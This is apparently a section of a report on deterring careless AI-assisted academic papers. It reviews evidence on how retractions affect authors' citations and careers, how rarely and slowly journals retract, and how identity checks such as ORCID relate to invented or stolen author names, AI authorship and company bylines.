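Authors will fear for their reputations only if they have reason to think others have lost theirs. The best evidence on the size of that loss, *L* in the deterrence condition, comes from retractions. A retraction is public, has a date and names the paper's authors, so researchers can compare how those authors fared afterwards with how similar people without retractions did. Most of these studies cover papers from before language models could write, so applying their findings to AI slop takes some guesswork.

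### What happens to an author's earlier papers

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) tracked citations to sound papers that authors had published before one of their other papers was retracted. Those earlier papers hadn't changed, so a drop in citations would probably mean that people had changed their minds about the author. The study used retractions from 2000 onwards in the Web of Science, a large citation database, and excluded authors with more than one. This left 667 retracted papers and 1,737 authors with 45,039 earlier papers. The study compared each earlier paper with two others from the same field and year whose citations had followed nearly the same path until the retraction.

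When someone other than the authors had reported the problem, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by 4.7% in the first two years and by 12.5% after five years or more. The average loss was 6.9% a year. So the damage lasts and grows, though some of the later decline could come from authors who stop publishing and therefore stop citing themselves.

The loss is small in absolute terms. The average author had about 26 earlier papers, which together lost 2.4 citations a year, rising to 5.4 after five years. The retracted paper lost 2.9 a year. At one seller's 2025 price of $3 per citation, an author could replace the average loss on the earlier papers for about $7 a year. A drop of that size would hardly slow the growth of an h-index. But citations are an indirect sign of what colleagues think. A researcher may keep citing a relevant paper by someone they would never hire, so the true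 loss is probably larger than the citation counts indicate.

In about a fifth of the retractions, the authors had reported the error themselves. Lu and colleagues found no detectable loss of citations to those authors' earlier work. The errors people report themselves may be mostly innocent, or readers may reward honesty. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

*The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017), by Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger, compared faculty members in the United States who had a retraction with others who had published in the same journals at the same time. Citations to the earlier papers of those with a retraction fell by 10% on average, as if readers had concluded that the work was mediocre all along. The loss was 20% when the retraction involved misconduct, according to *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited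 Scientists With Multiple Retractions*. Eminent scientists lost more than ordinary ones after misconduct, but not after an honest mistake.

A famous name doesn't protect an author against a finding of misconduct, which helps deterrence in one respect. Similarly, in Kreps and Wilson's game, a single lapse reveals what kind of player someone is. But slop falls between misconduct and honest error. An author who publishes a language model's invented references without checking them can say, perhaps truthfully, that it was a mistake. Whether readers accept this excuse could greatly affect *L*, and will probably depend on how many of them have done the same thing.

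### Which co-author pays

Most retracted papers have several authors, and readers often can't tell which of them was at fault. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019), Ginger Zhe Jin and colleagues studied how readers divide the blame. The title refers to the sociologist Robert Merton's "Matthew effect", the tendency for famous scientists to get most of the credit for joint work. The study again measured harm by citations to earlier papers, and found that a retraction did little harm to eminent members of a team. Less eminent members lost a substantial share of their citations, especially if they had an eminent co-author.

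This can be consistent with the finding that eminent scientists suffer more after misconduct, because the two studies made different comparisons. Azoulay and colleagues compared eminent scientists with ordinary ones across many retractions. Jin and colleagues compared members of the same team, where readers have to guess who was responsible. If readers know that the professor has a hundred sound papers and the student has two, it is reasonable for them to suspect the student, but unfair if the student did nothing wrong.

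Blaming the student more than the professor weakens deterrence, because the professor usually has more say over how much checking the group does. Suppose the two publish a careless paper that is worth 1 to each of them, there is a 10% chance that the carelessness is discovered, and whoever gets the blame loses 20. If readers blame the student with probability 0.8 and the professor with probability 0.1, the student's expected loss is 1.6 and the professor's is 0.2. The student would rather not publish, but the professor would still gain from publishing and probably makes the decision. Single-author papers, which have multiplied in mathematics, avoid this problem.

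### Who leaves and who recovers

Some researchers stop publishing around the time one of their papers is retracted. In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023) traced 14,579 authors whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015. They counted an author as having left publishing after a last paper or at the start of an unusually long gap. Among those who had left by 2020, 45.9% left around the time of the retraction (29% in the same year and 16.9% in the year before).

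The figure doesn't show that a retraction ends nearly half of all careers, because it leaves out everyone who was still publishing in 2020 and includes people who would have left anyway. For example, a student who writes one paper and then takes a job in industry will seem to leave "around the time of retraction" if the journal retracts the paper within a year.

A better test is to compare them with similar people. Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 of them with researchers of the same gender and discipline, at similarly ranked institutions, who had about as many papers and collaborators when the faulty paper came out. Those with a retraction stopped publishing earlier. People within three years of their first paper were much more likely to stop than established researchers. This fits the idea that *L* is largest for newcomers, who have little other work to be judged on.

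Authors also tended to leave earlier, relative to their matches, when the retraction attracted more attention in the news and on social media. Publicity may have pushed them out, although the most publicised cases are also likely to be the worst. But in the six months before and after the retraction, 75.4% of the papers received no online mention in the database the researchers used, and even a permanent link between a paper and its author can't harm the author if nobody follows it.

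Authors who kept publishing after a retraction did surprisingly well. Memon and colleagues matched 2,348 of them with similar researchers who had no retractions and followed both groups for five years. Those with a retraction kept more of their old collaborators and gained more new ones. The collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive than those their matches kept, but their new collaborators were more highly cited. After retractions for mistakes, the quality of collaborators did not clearly differ between the two groups. After retractions for misconduct, the new collaborators were more productive and more highly cited than those of the matches.

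This doesn't show that a retraction is good for anyone's network, because those whom colleagues considered guilty may have left, leaving mostly people with a convincing explanation. Some of those who stayed may also have worked harder to find collaborators because they needed them. Still, many people remain in science after a retraction and find others willing to publish with them, so for them *L* is much less than the loss of a career.

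These results best describe researchers with a single bad paper, because the main analyses left out the cases that most resemble mass-produced slop. Memon and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, excluded repeat offenders. Memon and colleagues also excluded bulk retractions, in which a publisher withdraws a batch of papers at once.

### How rarely and how late journals retract

Even a severe penalty does little to deter people if it is almost never imposed. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) counted 46,087 retractions among the 42.6 million papers that ten publishers had published since 1997, or about one for every 925 papers. If an author had only that chance of being caught, *L* would have to be 925 times the gain from a careless paper to deter it, even if the penalty came immediately and there was no doubt about who was to blame.

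A careless paper should be more likely to be retracted than an average one. If one paper in ten is careless and journals retract only those, a careless paper's chance of retraction rises to about 1%, and the loss has to be about 92 times the gain to deter carelessness. Losing a career might be that bad for a professor, but losing a few per cent of citations isn't. These sums leave out recent papers that journals have yet to retract, and reputational damage without a retraction.

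The chance of retraction depends heavily on where the paper appears. Elsevier has retracted 4 papers in every 10,000 and Hindawi 320. The gap overstates any difference in their authors' carelessness, because another publisher, Wiley, bought Hindawi in 2021, and investigations over the next few years led to thousands of retractions. Somebody who sold or bought a place on a Hindawi paper in 2020 could hardly have foreseen that. Unexpected retractions can't deter the people they catch, although they may worry later authors.

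*Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) gives a more recent estimate for the biomedical literature. It followed about 10.5 million papers, of which journals retracted 4,323, or about one in 2,400, between February 2024 and October 2026. The rate was 0.035% for papers that cited no retracted work and 0.83% for those that cited three or four retracted papers. Part of this difference arises because bad papers cluster in certain journals, but papers that cited retracted work still had about three times the odds of retraction of other papers from the same journal and year. Readers could use such links to decide which papers to check first, although more than 99% of the papers that cited three or four retracted ones were not retracted in those 32 months.

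Retractions may not be keeping up with the growth in papers. Journals retracted over 10,000 papers in 2023, a record due in large part to Hindawi, while RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* counts 6,844 retraction notices issued in 2025. The two totals come from different databases, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* mentions research by Richardson and colleagues, who found that paper mills' output was growing faster than journals and others could correct it. One of the researchers compared fighting the mills to "emptying an overflowing bathtub with a spoon".

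Slow retraction weakens the deterrent less than the rarity of retraction does. In Oppenlaender's data, half of IEEE's retractions came within 41 days of publication. The median was about a year and a half at Elsevier and 4.3 years at PLoS, which publishes mostly biology and medicine. For an author who discounts the future by 10% a year, a 4.3-year wait reduces the penalty by a little over a third. A one-in-a-hundred chance of being caught reduces the expected penalty far more. *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network* (2023) reports that 90% of the retracted papers in its data were retracted within ten years, and that the longest took thirty. These delays are all underestimates, since the data can't include papers that journals will retract in the future.

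### Retracted papers and their authors carry on

Scientists cite papers less after they are retracted, but they don't stop. According to *Continued use of retracted papers*, one early study found 2,034 citations to 235 biomedical papers after their retraction. In a later sample of 250 papers, citations fell for 240 when compared over equal periods before and after retraction. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cut citations to less than half, but retracted papers still received about two each per year, more than many sound papers get. These citations can still raise the authors' h-indexes.

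Some authors cite a retracted paper to warn others about it, but many don't know it was retracted. Asking a chatbot may not help them find out. Retraction Watch describes a test in which Metze and colleagues gave chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, and fifty were papers of his that had not been retracted. The rest were by other people named J. Boldt. The chatbots' answers were unreliable. If people start using chatbots to check job candidates, they could clear someone responsible for bad work or blame a researcher with the same name.

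Boldt has 129 retractions in Oppenlaender's data. Of the 148,508 authors there, 15,608 have at least two retractions and 1,482 have at least five. *The Ripple Effect* reports an average gap of only half a year between one retraction and the author's next, which suggests that one discovery leads investigators to go back through the rest of an author's work. Authors with several retractions therefore usually didn't reoffend after getting caught, and their records don't prove that punishment doesn't work.

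The long lists do show how much someone can publish before anybody stops them. The twenty careless papers in the earlier example raise the same problem, although Boldt did this without AI.

The worst offenders seem to lose their standing eventually. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* found that several authors with many retractions were still among the most cited scientists over their whole careers, but only a minority of them were in the latest single year. Lost reputation may explain the difference, though retirement would have a similar effect. A committee that looks only at career totals would not see the decline.

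### Slop that nobody can retract

Most slop will never reach the stage where these penalties apply. Under the usual rules, as Oppenlaender summarises them, a retraction is warranted when serious flaws invalidate a paper's findings or when there is evidence of misconduct such as plagiarism or invented data. Pointlessness isn't grounds for retraction. In May 2025, Times Higher Education's *Flood of AI-assisted research ‘weakening quality of science’* reported a surge of low-quality AI-assisted papers based on a single US health dataset. Such a paper may correctly report that two columns in the dataset are correlated. If nobody thought about whether the correlation meant anything, the paper is careless, but it may contain no false statement that would justify a retraction. Hallucinated references are easier to prove, but an editor can correct the reference list and leave the paper in place.

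Publishers also have different thresholds for retraction. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many computer science conferences, calls its own "extremely high". It has retracted 354 papers, almost all from two sets of conference proceedings in 2021 whose peer review had been compromised. The ACM didn't mention plagiarism or misconduct in any of the retraction notices. It also keeps some removed works in an archive closed to the public, so outsiders can't check what was in them or who wrote them.

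People usually ignore a thin paper, and the author suffers no penalty. Even a public failure may not matter much. *Self-correction in science* notes that a failed replication reduces the original paper's citations far less than a retraction does, if at all.

Colleagues can still form a low opinion of someone without any formal finding. Landymore's *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*, in the magazine Futurism, describes a dispute of this kind that the Guardian reported in December 2025. Kevin Zhu, who had recently finished a bachelor's degree at the University of California, Berkeley, said he had published 113 papers on AI that year. Of these, 89 were due to appear at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. Zhu runs Algoverse, where school and college students pay $3,325 for a 12-week online course and are expected to submit work to AI conferences. Many of these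 students are his co-authors.

Hany Farid, a computer science professor at Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster" and said Zhu could not have contributed meaningfully to them all. Farid was "fairly convinced" that AI had produced the whole thing. Zhu would neither confirm nor deny that AI had written the papers. He said his teams relied on "standard productivity tools", such as reference managers and spellcheckers, and sometimes used a language model to tidy up the wording.

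If Zhu's reply is accurate, this is a normal and acceptable use of AI. Landymore doesn't point to an error in any of the papers, and a large number of papers doesn't prove that any particular one is careless. But 113 papers a year is about one every three days, so it's fair to ask how much one person could have contributed to each. The ICMJE's authorship rules would be hard to meet at that pace. Someone would have to check each paper to settle the matter, and Farid said he couldn't carefully read a hundred technical papers in a year.

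It was always clear whose name was on the papers, as the proposal requires, and criticism came within months, much sooner than most retractions. But critics publicly judged one man's output as a whole, without saying which papers were good. That is unfair to any student who did careful work for one of those papers. It's also hard to say how much such criticism hurts him. A professor who reads it may decide not to hire him, but families choosing a course may care more about the number of accepted papers.

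### Will authors still correct themselves and take risks?

A harsh and permanent penalty could make authors hide their mistakes. Readers forgive self-reported errors, but that may not be enough to make people come forward. Consider an author who discovers a serious error in a published paper and cares only about citations. By Lu and colleagues' averages, the author loses 2.9 citations a year by retracting it. An author who stays silent loses nothing unless someone else finds the error, in which case the loss is those 2.9 plus another 2.4 from earlier papers. Silence therefore loses fewer citations on average unless the chance of exposure is above about 55%, or about 35% using the larger loss that appears after five years. Few authors face so high a chance of exposure, so those who do come forward presumably act out of conscience or because they know somebody is already asking questions.

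A larger penalty could encourage corrections if it spared people who report themselves. Suppose an author who owns up loses one paper, while an author exposed by someone else loses that paper and suffers a further loss equal to 20 papers. Owning up is then the better choice once the chance of exposure exceeds about 5%. If those who own up suffer the same further loss, it is never the better choice. So the effect of lasting accountability on honesty depends largely on whether the record shows who reported the problem and why.

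Many retraction notices don't explain why the paper was retracted. In Oppenlaender's data, 9,526 of IEEE's 10,094 retractions carry a label meaning that the notice gave little or no information. Someone who reads one of these notices ten years later can't tell whether the researcher committed fraud or found and reported a bug in their own code. But if voluntary retractions were fully forgiven, a careless author could use a paper to get a job and then retract it. Journals could reduce this problem by forgiving authors who report a subtle error but not those who never opened the papers they cited.

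Ambitious work raises a similar difficulty, since a bold claim is more likely to be wrong even if its authors checked everything they could. Suppose readers eventually find flaws in 30% of careful but risky papers and 4% of careful and safe ones. If they blame the authors in four cases out of five, and the loss equals the value of 20 ordinary papers, the risky paper would have to be worth about 4.2 ordinary papers more than the safe one to make up for the extra risk. A young researcher without a permanent job would be sensible to choose the safe topic.

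This danger seems modest at present. Journals rarely retract a careful study just because it turned out to be wrong, failed replications have little effect on citations, and authors who made honest mistakes seem to keep collaborators of the same quality. But these studies cover only people who had already published, so they miss the risky projects that others were too nervous to start. The danger would grow if software began to find thousands of errors in old papers and listed them under the authors' names without distinguishing bold ideas that failed from references that nobody had opened.

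## Can a name be tied to one accountable person for years?

A bad paper can have consequences for its author ten years later only if people can still tell who wrote it. A printed name often isn't enough. Many researchers share a name, and others publish under several because they change their name when they marry, transliterate it in different ways or include a middle initial only some of the time.

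A persistent identifier is a permanent code assigned to a researcher. Readers can use it to see which papers belong to the same account, but not whether a real person owns the account or whether that person wrote or checked the papers.

### How ORCID works

The dominant system for identifying researchers is ORCID, which a non-profit of the same name has run since 2012. Each researcher gets a 16-character code, called an iD, and a public record listing their papers, employers and grants. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) puts the number of iDs at over 25 million. To register, a researcher confirms an email address or signs in through an institution.

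To authenticate an author's iD, a journal's submission system sends the author to sign in on ORCID's website, and ORCID passes the iD back to the journal. If authors typed in their iDs instead, anyone could enter someone else's. When the paper appears, the publisher includes the iD in the data it sends to Crossref, a registry of scholarly papers, and Crossref can then add the paper to the author's ORCID record automatically. ORCID calls such entries "Trust Markers" because they come from a publisher, university or funder and not just from the researcher.

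Signing in proves that the person submitting the paper controls the account, but it works just as well for an account opened under an invented name with a free email address. A person with two email addresses can open two accounts, so an iD isn't the once-in-a-lifetime identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed. Vidal and Monperrus report that AI identities have registered with identifier systems meant for people. Trust markers make an empty fake account look suspicious, but they confirm only that a publisher printed a paper under that iD, so someone who bought a place on the paper gets the same marker as someone who wrote it.

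ORCID records also have gaps. ORCID cites an Australian analysis in which the average record was 55% complete, the second-best result among countries with over 50,000 researchers. Many publishers used to require an iD only from the corresponding author, who handles the submission, and some still collect few from co-authors. A co-author who never signed in may not know that the paper exists. Researchers also maintain their own records, so an ORCID page is more like a CV than a disciplinary file. Someone looking for a person's retractions would do better to search for the iD in the data attached to the papers.

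### Layers of checks

Publishers have started to discuss stronger checks. *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report by STM, the trade association of scientific publishers, distinguishes a person's identity from their credibility. It compares identity to the PIN that proves a bank card is yours, and credibility to your credit history. An impressive history is useless if nobody can show that it belongs to the person submitting the paper. If a journal can have only one of the two, STM prefers a verified identity, because this at least gives someone a way to hold the author accountable.

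In March 2025 the association proposed a Researcher Identity Verification Framework, which it outlined in *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing*. A journal first decides how much risk it faces. It then offers users several ways to prove who they are, judges the evidence by a consistent standard, and acts on the result. Someone applying to edit a special issue should face stricter checks than a co-author, because a corrupt guest editor can let in dozens of bad papers. The checks that STM discusses differ in what they prove and how they fail:

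| Check | What it proves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to an email address | The user controls the address | Anyone can open a free account under any name |
| University email or sign-in | A university gave someone this account | The owner lends it, a thief steals it or a corrupt administrator creates it |
| Record of earlier work | The account has a history | Some of the history may be false, and newcomers have none |
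| Passport or driving licence | A real person has this legal name | It says nothing about research, and many people would find it intrusive |
| Direct contact with the author | Somebody answers questions about the paper | Staff can't do it for thousands of submissions |

STM asked publishers which tricks they found when they investigated fraud, and twelve replied with what STM called their "best educated guesses". Fake accounts with free email services came first, and dishonest people using their own email addresses came second. Because free accounts were so frequent, the report concludes that journals could defend themselves by requiring institutional identity. That would probably stop many fake accounts, but the second trick suggests that a lot of fraud involves no false identity.

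Few journals have tightened their checks. Lloyd, a member of STM's working group, wrote in April 2026 that most submission systems still accepted a personal email address as proof of identity. He runs a company that sells identity services, so he has an interest in saying this, but the association's own description matches his. Richard Northover, who coordinated the framework, told publishers in a presentation that they could choose whether to adopt any of it.

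Lloyd recommends starting with small steps, such as sending a one-time code to every address and rewarding people who register a university email. Paper mills depend on creating identities cheaply, he argues, so even a small added cost could make them unprofitable. This argument is convincing for fake reviewers, since a mill may need hundreds of them, but less so for authors. A mill that charges thousands of dollars for a place on a paper can afford a few dollars for a check, and its customers use their real identities anyway.

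### Names that people sell, steal or invent

When a paper mill sells authorship of a paper, the buyer's name still identifies a real person. The buyer works where the paper says and can pass every check in the table, but falsely claims to have done the work. The buyer can still be blamed, and deserves some of the blame. The mill isn't named anywhere, so if a journal retracts the paper, the mill loses at most a customer.

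Other names belong to real scholars who never saw the paper. Dominy (2026) reports in *Identity Theft in Academia* that Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering in Athens, learned in September 2024 that a journal he had never heard of had published a business paper under his name. The paper already had three citations. Spinellis wrote a case study of the journal, the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research*, which had published 220 papers. By his account, the largest group were papers that the journal itself had probably generated with AI and credited to unsuspecting scholars, some of whom had died before the supposed publication date. Other papers had authors who had paid to be listed, and a minority were real research by real scientists.

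Predatory journals, which take authors' money without doing proper review, borrow famous names to look respectable to paying customers. Spinellis relied partly on an AI-text detector, which can be wrong about any single paper, but no detector is needed to tell that a paper submitted in a dead person's name is misattributed.

Researchers whose names are used without permission can be blamed for the fraud. In April 2026 the cardiologist Eric Topol discovered a paper under his name that he hadn't written, and told his more than one million followers. The paper, journal and publisher disappeared from the web within hours. But the fraudsters had also listed real researchers as editors without their knowledge, and the publicity made them look complicit. One of them, Zarnie Khadjesari of the University of East Anglia, had to defend herself on social media and called the experience "exhausting and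 emotional". Few scholars have Topol's audience, so a paper falsely attributed to a less famous researcher could easily stay up for years.

A third kind of author is invented. Language models asked to make up an expert tend to choose the same few names. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used this habit to look for invented authors. They gave models from three companies 30 prompts asking for a fictional expert, and similar sets asking for two or three experts who work together. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name "Elena Vasquez" in about two thirds of its single-expert answers. When the prompt asked for a pair, Vasquez appeared with "Marcus Chen" 23% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93% of single-expert answers, and the GPT models most often used "Elara Voss".

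The researchers then searched for the names and found 436 publication records on ResearchGate, a network for sharing papers, with authors from their list whom they could not trace to a real person. They also counted pages where two of the surnames appeared together. For a comparison set of ordinary surnames, the count was 2 to 11 pages in most months. For the invented authors' surnames, it started at a similar level, rose sharply in December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026.

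The largest find was on Zenodo, a public repository that CERN operates. Anyone with a free account can get a DOI there, the permanent code that identifies a document (Maiberg, 2026, *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*). Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles that had appeared beside the invented names but had no entry in Crossref. They found 1,655 records attributed to these journals. The records gave publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but the agency that registers the DOIs had logged 99% of them in March and April 2026. It logged about 25 a day, so somebody had evidently automated the process.

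Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the researchers hadn't searched for her. This is good evidence that a language model supplied the names. But a search for known names would catch few of the papers, since even her 77 are less than 5% of the total. Language models are also using her name less, and it appeared in only 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's single-expert answers.

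Real people called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen certainly exist, and Brzozowski and Chung concede that some of the authors they classified as invented might be real. A reader who has heard about the invented authors may now distrust a genuine Dr Vasquez. One ResearchGate profile, verified with an email address at a Nigerian university, lists 35 papers on subjects from oil refining to farming, several with invented co-authors. The researchers call it a synthetic research group, but the verified address could belong to a real person who made up colleagues, or to someone whose account a stranger was using.

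### What identity checks could stop

Invented authors are the easiest target. In the deterrence condition, *a* is zero for them, so no penalty matters, however large. If journals and repositories made every author sign in with a verified account, the person behind the Zenodo records would have to use a real name, steal one or go elsewhere. Backdating could also defeat a check based on publication history by making a week-old author appear to have years of experience. A new paper with an old date should therefore arouse suspicion, and the registration date is public.

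Checks at honest journals don't protect scholars like Spinellis and Topol, because the journal itself was the forger. Nathaniel Gore of JMIR Publications is building a registry, opensci.id, that would list researchers with their affiliations and papers. As Dominy describes it, a journal could flag authors who don't match the registry. That would catch invented people, but not a forger who copies a real scholar's name and university. Stopping that requires asking the scholar. For example, Google Scholar and other databases could credit a paper only after each named author clicks a link to confirm it through their own account. A forger would then have to break into every one of those accounts.

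Confirmation would also help when a real author lists colleagues as co-authors without asking them. False claims of co-authorship were among the most common and serious problems reported in STM's survey.

Identity checks don't stop someone who willingly signs slop. Suppose a doctoral student lets a language model write a paper, signs in with a university account, authenticates an ORCID iD and shows a passport. Everyone now knows who signed the paper, but nobody is any more likely to find its flaws. Verification changes the decision to publish only when someone would have taken the risk because their identity was in doubt.

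Better identity checks might even make a paper mill's product more valuable, since a publication with verified authors looks more respectable on a CV. A journal would need to test whether the authors can explain the work, by asking for the raw data or interviewing one of them, which takes staff time.

### Why AI systems are not authors

Journals had to decide early whether a language model could be an author. In March 2023, *Critical Care* published a correction (Salvagno, Taccone and Gerli, 2023) that revised the author list of a paper the three had written with ChatGPT's help. The publisher's reason was much the same as the ICMJE's, and most publishers now have a similar rule.

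In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that AI systems that can carry out research on their own can't be morally responsible for what they contribute, so the scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what they did and answer questions about the results. A practical version of this argument is enough for deterrence. A language model has no job to lose and won't apply for grants in later years, so putting its name on a paper gives nobody a reason to check the paper.

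The opposing argument is that authorship also tells readers where the ideas came from. Levy (2024), in *AI Authorship*, denies that authors must be able to bear responsibility. *Mathematics is not rational really* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who would consider an AI an author if it independently read the literature and solved problems it found there. He was explaining why he hadn't signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration.

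These views conflict because a byline both gives credit and shows who is responsible for the work. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 panel of statistics editors at which an audience member asked who should get the credit when a system produces correct and creative research. The editors could not say, but they agreed that the named humans must be able to answer for every claim. Journals could list who or what did the work separately from who answers for it, and lasting accountability would need only the second list.

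Others object that a ban on listing AI as an author is unenforceable because nobody can reliably tell AI text from human text. Pennock replies that journals could never reliably detect human ghostwriters either, and nobody concluded that ghostwriting was acceptable. This defends the ban well as an ethical standard. But a rule that authors can break unnoticed won't deter many of them, so the ban does little to ensure that the listed human has read the paper.

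### An AI with a scholarly profile

In *Project Rachel*, Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026) tested how the publishing system would treat an AI author. They invented a scholar called Rachel So and used AI to write more than ten papers in her name between March and October 2025, mostly about AI and academic publishing. Journals and preprint servers don't accept AI authors, so the researchers put the papers on an ordinary web server and set up a Google Scholar profile for her.

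In August 2025 a bachelor's thesis at a Swedish university cited one of Rachel So's papers. Each paper said that its author was "an AI scientist", but the profile did not, and the researchers think the student probably didn't know. That month *PeerJ Computer Science* also invited So to review a manuscript, apparently without realising that she didn't exist. The researchers declined. These results are modest, but an editor has good reason to check a reviewer's identity, and this one evidently didn't do so thoroughly.

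Monperrus and colleagues favour accepting AI authors openly. They suggest reserving ORCID iDs for humans, with stricter authentication, and creating a separate identifier for AI. Vidal and Monperrus have since built an early version, AICID. An operator must sign in with an ORCID iD to register an AI system, and the public record names the operator, the model and its version. Journals would include the AICID in a paper's metadata, so databases could label or filter AI-written work automatically. If somebody later finds invented data in a paper, they could use the record to trace it to the person who registered the AI.

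The proposal has the right structure for accountability because it labels the AI and holds its human operator responsible. But it relies on ORCID to establish that the operator is human, and an ORCID account can be fake. Operators also decide when an AI system has changed enough to need a new code, so someone whose system has produced several bad papers could register it again after the next model release. Readers would then have to judge the operator's whole record, not just the papers under the latest code.

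A bigger difficulty is that nobody has to register. Vidal and Monperrus say publishers could use the codes to reject AI-authored manuscripts automatically. A publisher that did so would punish people who disclose their AI systems, while people who produce slop would keep submitting it under their own names.

### Can a company answer for a paper?

AI companies now publish research themselves, and they sign it in different ways. When an OpenAI model settled a famous question of Paul Erdős's about distances between points, the technical paper listed only "OpenAI" as its author. A computer science blog named the OpenAI researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a later post on the same blog, reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the result was an achievement of the whole company. The post's author agrees with him about this paper.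 Anthropic instead lists its model Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

Readers learn more about how the work was done from Anthropic's practice. OpenAI's makes it clearer whom to complain to, since a company can decide to correct a paper and a model can't. Claude's reputation would also be a poor guide to the quality of a paper, because careful and careless people use the same model. Readers can learn from its record how reliable the model tends to be, but not whether anyone checked a particular paper. Neither name identifies a person, though a physics paper from February 2026 came closer. It listed Kevin Weil, an OpenAI employee, as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett in *What does generative AI mean for science?*

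A company's reputation has some advantages over a person's. OpenAI has far more to lose than a doctoral student, and it probably won't have left research by 2030. Its papers also attract attention, so somebody is more likely to find the errors. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. By comparison, Elsevier's retractions typically take a year and a half.

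Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but that isn't yet an error rate, because nobody can read 722 mathematics papers in a day. If it holds up, it is impressively low. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, wrote in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that software can check, so readers hardly need to trust the company about whether those are correct. People still need to read the other 400 or so to check them.

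The quick withdrawal shows that OpenAI was willing to correct itself publicly, but not that fear of embarrassment made anyone check the papers beforehand. The company's standing depends mostly on its products, and a few wrong proofs among hundreds of right ones will hardly affect it. Other criticism had little visible effect. In August, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett) reported mathematicians' complaints about ten earlier results. In September, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) described a dispute over credit for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which the company denied any ties to other research. The much larger release followed a month later, but the complaints were about conduct and credit, so the company may have seen no reason to publish less.

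Company authorship also changes employees' incentives. An employee who isn't named on a paper can't list it as their own publication, which removes much of the usual personal gain. They can also move to another company without taking any of the blame with them. The decision to publish then depends on what managers want, and they may value a very large number of results.

For each paper, a company could name an employee who has checked it and will answer for it. If a proper check took one week, 722 papers would keep one person busy for almost 14 years, or fifty people for about 14 weeks. If that were too expensive, the company could publish more slowly or label some papers as unchecked. What works for OpenAI wouldn't work for everyone, because a paper mill can set up a company with an impressive name in an afternoon, publish through it and close it when complaints arrive. A company name therefore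 deserves trust only if its owners would lose a lot by abandoning it.

### What strict identity would cost

Requiring a university email would shut out some honest researchers. STM notes that some researchers have no institutional inbox, and that others prefer a personal address because they move between employers. Universities in some parts of the world lack the technology for secure sign-in, and independent scholars may have no institution. Lloyd warns that journals could be "replacing an integrity problem with an exclusion problem" unless these researchers have equally good ways to prove who they are.

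A passport check is one alternative, but it raises privacy concerns. Publishers would have to handle each author's sensitive documents or pay another company to do so. Biometric Update's *Safeguarding research integrity with digital identity verification* quotes Hylke Koers of STM's technology arm as saying that verification must respect privacy and not create "undue barriers". STM also expects some authors to move to the journals that require the least verification. Dishonest authors would have the strongest reason to move, but busy honest ones might too.

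A researcher who changes their name after marrying or transitioning can keep the same iD, so their earlier work still counts and nobody can escape a bad record by changing a surname. But if the public record shows both names, it can reveal a gender transition or help an abusive former partner find someone. Journals can avoid this by replacing the old name on earlier papers and keeping the iD, since accountability requires only that the papers stay linked to the same person.

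Pseudonyms are harder to tie to one accountable person. Monperrus and colleagues mention that some researchers have used pen names to protect themselves or to write about controversial subjects. A trusted institution could know who the author is without telling readers. University sign-in systems can already work this way. The university can confirm to a website that a user is a member, withhold the user's name and keep a log in case of trouble.

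Authors who publish under pseudonyms could claim only the papers that turn out well. Suppose someone publishes ten careless papers under ten pseudonyms and readers find the flaws in one. The author can still claim the other nine when applying for a job, and loses credit for one paper without damaging their reputation. To prevent this, the institution would have to give each person a single pseudonym for all their pseudonymous papers. Someone who moved to another university could still get a new pseudonym, unless the two universities compared their lists of pseudonym holders.

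Strict identity checks also make mistakes more harmful. A scholar who finds a strange paper under their name can now plausibly say that anyone could have put it there. Once readers believe that a verified account proves authorship, a scholar with a hijacked account will find it harder to convince them. A fair system would need a quick way to dispute a paper and people to investigate the disputes.

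These burdens would fall more heavily on newcomers, including many of the people behind the growth in mathematics papers, than on established professors, who have university accounts and long records. A check based on publication history couldn't distinguish a gifted amateur from someone posting their first piece of slop. A passport would identify each of them, but an editor would still have to read their papers to know which was slop.

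## What has happened where venues penalise or limit named authors?

Moderators and editors can't read everything closely, so several venues have started to act on signs that are quick to spot, such as an invented reference or an unusually large number of papers from one person. The main test is arXiv, which introduced four restrictions between October 2025 and October 2026. Losing access to it hurts researchers who rely on it to reach readers.

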